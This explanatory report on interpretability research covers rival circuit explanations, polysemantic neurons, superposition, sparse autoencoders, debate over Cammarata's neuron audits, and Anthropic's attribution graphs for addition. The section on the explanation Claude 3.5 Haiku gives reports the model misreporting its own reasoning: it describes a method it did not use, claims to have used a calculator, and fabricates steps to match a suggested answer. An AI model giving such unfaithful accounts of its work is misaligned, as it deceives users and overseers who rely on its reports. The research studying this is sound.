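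Another experiment shows that researchers may learn little from a group of neurons that passes the usual checks. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The model depended on these neurons, but their values hardly varied between questions, so they gave no sign of holding information about any particular city.

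Yavuz calls the study pilot-scale. It covers at most 11 two-step questions per model, changes activations only at the last token of the prompt, and considers only subsets of the 12 neurons chosen at the start. He identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers and did not check what the model would write. Larger circuits provide related evidence. According to Yavuz, Chen and colleagues (2026) found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each small and faithful to the model's behaviour.

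### Two networks that draw the same skull

The examples so far have each involved several explanations of one network. The two exclusive-or networks at the start of this report showed the converse, since they gave the same answers but had different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every position produces a picture of what that neuron contributes.

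One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks that generated the chosen images, adding neurons and connections over time. This network came to draw a skull, although nobody had set out to make one. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

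The two networks differ in their hidden neurons. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons produce a disorderly patchwork of pictures, and symmetry appears only at the output. One weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning.

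Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation. They suspect that fracture makes it harder for a network to generalise, create and keep learning.

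The contrast within the skull networks holds up well. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network might look orderly if its features lay along combinations of neurons. The disorder remained when they looked at such combinations and when they changed the weights in random directions. They found the same contrast with two other pictures and in networks that use only ReLU. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper, but they have published the full set.

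The cause of the difference is less clear. People chose the evolved network's ancestors by eye, and symmetry appeared in them long before the skull did. The trained network had to match the finished picture from the start. Woolley and Stanley had earlier run the same evolutionary algorithm towards fixed target pictures without human guidance, and it produced much larger networks than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

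These networks are very different from language models. Each skull network learned only one picture, so it was never trained on a second face that might have led it to represent symmetry. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and propose training on many skulls as a future experiment. Their evidence from larger models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake.

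Such errors are weak evidence about internals. GPT-3 might have had a single adding mechanism that sometimes received the wrong numbers. If a network can give correct answers with fractured internals, as the skull suggests, then GPT-4's success doesn't show that the problem has gone. Only looking inside the model could settle the question, and no one can display a language model's neurons over all its inputs, as one can for a network that generates a picture.

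### Choosing among explanations

One response is to tighten the tests until only one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues found that using simplicity as a tie-breaker did not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank the same explanations differently. Grading explanations by the proofs they allow gives a clearer ranking, but two rival explanations could still get the same grade.

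A more promising way to tighten the tests is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction requires this, but interchange interventions, as commonly used, do not. In the network with the copied neuron, someone who names only h₁ would also have to say what h₃ does. The requirement would rule out many of the rival circuits, but make explanations longer and harder to find.

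Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Many of the 45,543 readings and most of the differences among the Pythia circuits may be harmless in this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

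The comparison with physics fails when rival explanations agree on every tested input but differ on others, as the two exclusive-or networks do. Someone who wants to rule out rare, dangerous behaviour can't treat such explanations as equivalent.

The remaining response is to judge an explanation by its use in prediction or control, as Sharkey and colleagues do. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this standard helped. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate "dormant pathways", which would misrepresent how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that those explanations still supported prediction and control. Both groups could be right, because they judged the explanations by different standards.

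Usefulness is the most workable of these standards, as long as the test includes cases unlike the ones that produced the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' map looked excellent but failed on new names. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed even a test on new questions, and only a test using activations from other questions showed that they held nothing specific to the answer. A person who only wants to switch off a behaviour may not care about either failure. The second failure matters more to someone who wants to know how the network finds a capital city, because the neurons gave reliable control without explaining the answer.

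## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Most of the circuits described so far consist of individual neurons. Describing a circuit neuron by neuron works well when each neuron has one clear function, such as holding a running maximum. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported a neuron that seemed to have two functions in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

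Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic, and there are many of them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

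A circuit diagram made of such neurons would be hard to read, because an active neuron could indicate a lipstick or a boar. The cat-and-car neuron therefore raised the question of which units researchers should use to describe a network's computation.

### Features as directions

The main alternative to the neuron is a direction in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network gives each feature its own direction and adds up the directions of the features that are present:

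a = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here, a is the list of activations, each f is a feature's direction, and each s is that feature's strength in the current input. Arithmetic on a language model's representations of words gives the idea some support. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) explains that subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for Italy gives the numbers for Rome.

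A feature's direction need not line up with a neuron. Suppose two neurons represent a cat as (0.7, 0.7) and a car as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds equally to both, yet the two features remain perfectly separate, because the sum of the activations depends only on the cat and the difference only on the car. *Encoding and Propagation* attributes polysemantic neurons to this freedom in which directions represent features. Functions such as ReLU limit the freedom because they act on each neuron separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons, but some polysemantic neurons remain.

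The hypothesis doesn't cover every representation. The networks that learn modular addition, for example, represent a number as a point on a circle, which takes two directions instead of one.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition adds a further claim, that a network can have more feature directions than dimensions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

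cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. When only the cat is present, the sums are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. These unwanted values are called interference, and here ReLU turns them into zeros. Interference does damage only when several features are active together:

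| Features present | Activations | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for tree | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Without superposition, the network could give two features a neuron each and ignore the third, and its average squared error would then be p.

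| Probability of each feature | Error with superposition | Error when one feature is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Superposition is slightly worse for common features and about 66 times better for features that appear once in a hundred inputs. Most concepts are rare, since few sentences mention immunology or the Golden Gate Bridge. Features also interfere less in larger networks, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this example.

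Small networks do learn such arrangements. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which networks packed their features more tightly as the features became rarer, going from four features on three neurons to two on one, and eventually to eight on three. The article repeats a warning not to expect such neat shapes in a model like GPT-4.

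The experiment shows that networks can use superposition when they are short of neurons, but not that superposition produced the cat-and-car neuron. A neuron could also respond to both if the network represented features along axes rotated relative to its neurons, or if cats and cars shared a property that nobody has noticed.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study them. From 2023, the favoured tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It works as follows:

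1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations a at one layer.
2. Convert each a into a much longer list of numbers, f, using f = ReLU(Wa + b).
3. Rebuild the activations from that list, using â = Vf + c.
4. Adjust W, V, b and c by gradient descent to lower the loss.

The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the numbers in f at zero for any given input. The constant λ balances the two. Each column of V is a direction, kept at length 1 so that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and stretching V. Researchers then look at the texts that make each number in f large, and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

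The three-feature example shows why the penalty helps. When only the car is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the car's direction can rebuild them with a single value of 1, so its penalty is λ. An autoencoder that used the two neurons' own axes would need values of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty would be 1.37λ.

But the same penalty can lead the autoencoder to learn units that the network doesn't have. If cats and cars usually appeared together, the autoencoder could learn a combined cat-and-car direction, which would reconstruct the activations (0.5, 0.87) with a penalty of λ, compared with 2λ for two separate directions. A low loss therefore shows that a set of directions describes the activations compactly, but it doesn't show that the network's computation is divided in the same way.

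In 2023, researchers at Anthropic broke down a small transformer with 512 neurons into thousands of features, including one for God. In 2024, they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Lee describes features for immunology, coding errors, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. Boosting a feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature boosted, which brought every conversation round to the bridge.

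By 2025, confidence in sparse autoencoders had faded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different sets of features. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. The disagreement between teams is the most serious problem for anyone looking for the network's own units, because those units should not depend on who trained the autoencoder.

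### Readable features in random networks

A control experiment from 2025 showed that the usual scores for features prove little about what a network has learned. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and scored the resulting features by the standard method. In this method, a language model describes a feature from examples of text that activates it, and the score measures how well the description identifies new text that activates it. The features of the random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones.

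A transformer represents each word by its own list of numbers, and layers with random weights scramble those numbers without erasing the differences between them. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to the word "bridge". The description "the word bridge" will be accurate and score highly, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. The researchers suggested that the input may already be in superposition, which a random network would largely preserve, or that the random network may add to that superposition.

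The result doesn't show that every extracted feature is an artefact, and the researchers say some features of trained networks clearly come from learned computation. But the average score can't be used to identify those features, or to show that any exist. Researchers need to compare a feature's score with the score the same method gives on a network that has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues' work supports the same precaution, because some of their flexible maps fitted untrained language models perfectly.

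### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata, who helped report the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers can study neurons directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the company's valuation at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI employees gave the essay some of its warmest public praise.

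In his new interpretation, the neuron detects a V shape, which is found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. This also explains why the neuron responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and why round shapes suppress it. The essay says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

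Cammarata blames some of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons on poor tools and on the design of InceptionV1, whose late layers had to hold too much. He and his colleagues at first found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He says that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with later improvements to the architecture, even though the model size and training data are the same.

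For most of the rest, he proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, as training continues, adds patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

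The two theories disagree about why things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other combinations would have worked nearly as well. Under recursive generalisation, things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so the combination is informative.

Cammarata also thinks people have looked for the wrong kind of job for neurons to do. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as controlling what passes through the network.

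### Auditing GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B

The essay's most widely quoted figures come from audits of two language models:

| Model | What the audit covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | The model's 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood |

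The figures for GPT-2 XL come from the Hindustan Times. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is about 4 percentage points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" is a much larger source of uncertainty. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, a language model described each neuron, and the score depended on how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. Judging whether a neuron has one main meaning is a different test, and may be much easier to pass.

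The comparison with Qwen3-32B is even looser, because the model also differs. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the essay makes a real contribution, but warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

The audit of Qwen3-32B also counts "poles" instead of neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that is close to zero unless its input is positive. The other can be positive or negative, so the neuron has a positive and a negative pole, which the audit assesses separately. A neuron that detected legal terms at one pole and birds at the other would therefore count as two poles with one job each. Counting poles makes the percentage higher than counting neurons would, though it may be a sensible way to describe such a neuron, since the sign shows which job it is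 doing.

### The objections

Neel Nanda, who led the study of grokking and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

In the "do it yourself" example, each step in the chain is reasonable, but the ends have nothing visible in common. If a chain of associations is enough to establish a theme, a determined observer could probably connect lipstick to wild boars as well. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, insulin and other things, all of which are produced in Italy. The example is meant to show that a jumble can have a hidden theme, but it also shows how easily someone who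 wants a theme can find one.

The V-shape reading is better supported because it correctly separates foxes from Dobermanns, but the essay included no rigorous evaluation of its audits. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

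Nanda also objects that a description of each neuron would not explain what the neurons do together. In his example, as the Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or more.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts neurons (or poles) that someone can describe, while ARC wants an account precise enough to calculate how the network behaves. In the 432-parameter network, for example, ARC could describe five neurons but couldn't estimate the network's accuracy from those descriptions.

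Cammarata concedes much of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay raises the idea that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it "highly speculative".

### New tests of single neurons

The technical paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, meaning that few activations matter on any input, and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. All of the paper's authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire.

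They trace which earlier components make a neuron fire and group its activations into modes, each with its own cause. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They then test descriptions, for example by using them to predict activations or to write new text that should make the neuron fire, and compare neurons with random directions as a control. These tests partly address the complaint about rigour, but not the complaint about who did the testing.

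Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Yavuz cites a 2026 conference paper whose title states its finding, *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John", although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

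An active neuron always adds the same direction, or its reverse, to the residual stream, so if its output combined unrelated concepts, it would add them all at once. Shone and Dunlap found such combinations in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This is the best evidence so far against arbitrary mixtures in a neuron's output, but it doesn't refute Nanda's point about combinations. The "John" neuron doesn't determine which John the text is about, so other neurons have to. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

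### How to decide between the views

The theories predict different results from retraining InceptionV1 with different random starting weights. If superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron, retraining should often produce neurons that mix other, equally unrelated things. If recursive generalisation explains it, the same related groups should keep appearing.

Someone has to judge what counts as related, so the test needs a control. Researchers could group the images that activate each neuron, then make false groups by shuffling images between neurons. Judges who didn't know which groups were real would look for a theme in each and use it to predict which new images belong. If they did as well on the false groups as on the real ones, they would be reading the themes into the images. Running the same test on sparse-autoencoder features and random directions would show which units people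 can describe best.

Success would still not show that neurons are enough to explain a network. Testing that would require giving someone only the descriptions of the neurons and the connections between them, then asking them to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, or after a researcher switches off a particular group of neurons. If the predictions failed even though every description was accurate, the missing information would lie in how the neurons combine.

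## How a large language model adds two numbers

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace how features combine to produce a language model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. One of the second paper's simplest cases is the sum 36 + 59, which the model answers correctly without writing out any working.

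Addition suits this kind of study because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature is active. For most other tasks, they have to guess what a feature does from examples of text.

### Building an attribution graph

The method first replaces the model's neurons with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's calculation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already traced circuits with transcoders that each covered one layer. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

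To study a prompt, the researchers run the original model and record two things: how each token shares out its attention, and where the substitute's predictions are wrong. They then hold the attention fixed and add the errors back, so that the substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model:

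contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step removes the points and arrows that have little influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of points in the graph to a tenth and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and name each group.

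The graph describes the substitute, and the original model might work differently, so the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### An estimate and a last digit

For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues describe two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | What it takes from the two numbers | How it combines them | Result |
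|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Their rough sizes | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The size path raises the scores of answers near 92, and the last-digit path raises the scores of answers that end in 5. Both paths raise the score of 95. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so a size estimate that is off by less than 5 is still closer to the exact sum than to any other number with the right last digit. The more detailed graph in *Circuit Tracing* also has a path of medium precision.

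The middle step in each path is there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature had to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be an amount f(a) for the first number plus an amount g(b) for the second, and it would be active when the total was above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then both of these totals are positive:

f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3)

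The same four amounts make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be positive too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as 6 + 9, which they compare to entries in a lookup table.

The results of the interventions mostly fit the graph. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model gave 98 with high confidence, as if both last digits were 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures.

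The feature for 6 + 9 also works in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes started in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly predicts 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore has a general way to work out last digits, which it can use wherever the context calls for addition.

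### The explanation the model gives

The researchers also prompted the model to explain how it had got 95. The answer it generated was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9, as children learn to do at school. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add by whatever method training happened to produce.

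The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. The explanation and the graph differ over the tens digit, which depends on the carried 1 in the school method and on a separate estimate in the graph. The best evidence for the graph is that the estimate persisted when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path. The altered answers are weaker evidence, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does, so the school method would also give 98. Replacing 6 + 9 with 1 + 2, which carries nothing, would be a better test. The school method would then give 83, whereas an unchanged estimate of 92 would lead to 93.

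A sensible explanation of a correct answer is thus poor evidence of how the model reached it. But this is a single case, and the model explained its answer afterwards, with no written working to refer to. Written working can be part of the calculation. When Haiku wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

The written steps were misleading when the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand, and the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. Changing the suggested answer changed the written steps to match, but the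 same change in the square-root problem didn't affect the result.

### A bag of heuristics

Before Anthropic's study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models with public weights: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It concentrated on Llama3-8B. To find the components that matter, the researchers ran the model on a prompt such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activation with its value from a prompt such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

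They then kept only the important components and set the others to their average values. On a scale from 0 (every component at its average) to 1 (the full model), the correct answer scored 0.96. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score.

Most of these neurons seem to follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. No single rule picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. As an invented example, suppose three neurons follow these rules:

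| Rule | Answers that satisfy this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 150 to 180 |
| The result ends in 8 | 158, 168 and 178 |
| The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor simply memorise answers. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the models' behaviour the rules explain, and a match required an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that activated the neuron most and those that the rule predicted. The score of 0.96 shows that the researchers found the right components, but not how accurately the rules describe them.

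### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, they could approximate the representation of a number a with nine values. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T:

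cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A point that goes round a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. The proposed method of addition is the clock algorithm from the networks that learn modular addition. For 36 + 59, the rotations, measured in full turns, are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring whole turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
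| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | It ends in 95 |

The straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed, then inserted a representation of the original number. Inserting the model's own activations for that number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and inserting the helix approximation raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much, each at the layer where it worked best. An approximation using powers of the number raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect.

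This test covers only how the model represents one of the inputs. To study the rest of the calculation, the researchers looked at the last token, where the answer appears. A helix for a + b fitted the activations there well, and in some layers it fitted better than a general-purpose approximation with three times as many dimensions. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two input helices to the last token. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers.

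The evidence is stronger for the helix than for the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also starts from circles, so finding a helix at the start and end of the calculation doesn't establish what happens in between. The models also represent numbers in ways other than the helix. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix approximation kept only about 66% of the effect and did worse than a general-purpose approximation of the same size.

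### Whether the accounts conflict

The headline figures can't rank the accounts, because they measure different things:

| Account | Model behind the main figure | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The researchers chose not to measure how much their simplified graphs explain | None |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B | Share of the correct answer's score that the selected components keep | 96% |
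| Helix and rotation | GPT-J | Share of one input's effect that the helix keeps | 86% |

One team denies that the models use a robust algorithm, while another says which algorithm they use. Differences between models can't fully explain this apparent conflict, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the same neuron can fit both descriptions. For example, a wave with a period of 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5 has a height of 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and less for the rest. A neuron that is active only when the wave is above 0.9 therefore follows the rule "the sum ends in 5".

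Ameisen and colleagues see their findings as broadly in line with the heuristics and complementary to the helix. Their graph adds connections between the heuristics, with simple rules feeding into more precise ones. Some of their features, such as those for numbers that start with particular digits, don't fit the waves.

GPT-J's errors could help settle what remains in dispute. Exact rotation would always give the right sum, but the model gets about a fifth of sums wrong. Either its rotations are imprecise or some other process also affects the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark's intervention experiments used only sums that the model gets right, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to use each account to predict which sums the model will get wrong and what it will answer instead.

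### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A practised person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and testing it can take longer.

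The substitute is also far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues ran one on its own in place of the neurons of a small 18-layer model. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding easy ones that the original got right with at least 80% confidence. For Haiku, the substitute's normalised error in reproducing the layers' outputs was 21.7%. Adding the errors back gives the right output, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every point for the scrambled words was an error.

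Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information between tokens, only which information it moved. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to features on option B but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. The method works best when attention only fetches information and the interesting part of the calculation happens afterwards.

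Even a substitute with no errors could reach the same outputs as the original by different steps. In one comparison, a substitute built layer by layer produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to a single step. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misses any real interaction along the chain. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

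The labels on features can also be wrong. The researchers labeled a feature for 6 + 9 as one for any sum ending in 5, based on examples of ordinary text. They found the mistake only because they could check the feature against all possible sums. There is no such complete list of inputs for a feature related to, say, refusing harmful requests.

### Open models and the Jacobian lens

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, but they can use the method on open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free library on PyPI, builds attribution graphs for models with ready-made transcoders and lets users test features by altering them. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire also described its own work in *Replicating circuit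 tracing for a simple mechanism*. Replications on other models can test the method, but they can't confirm that Haiku adds in the way its graph suggests.

Anthropic's work of July 2026 bears more directly on the gap between what a model does and what it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a slight change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones:

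J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

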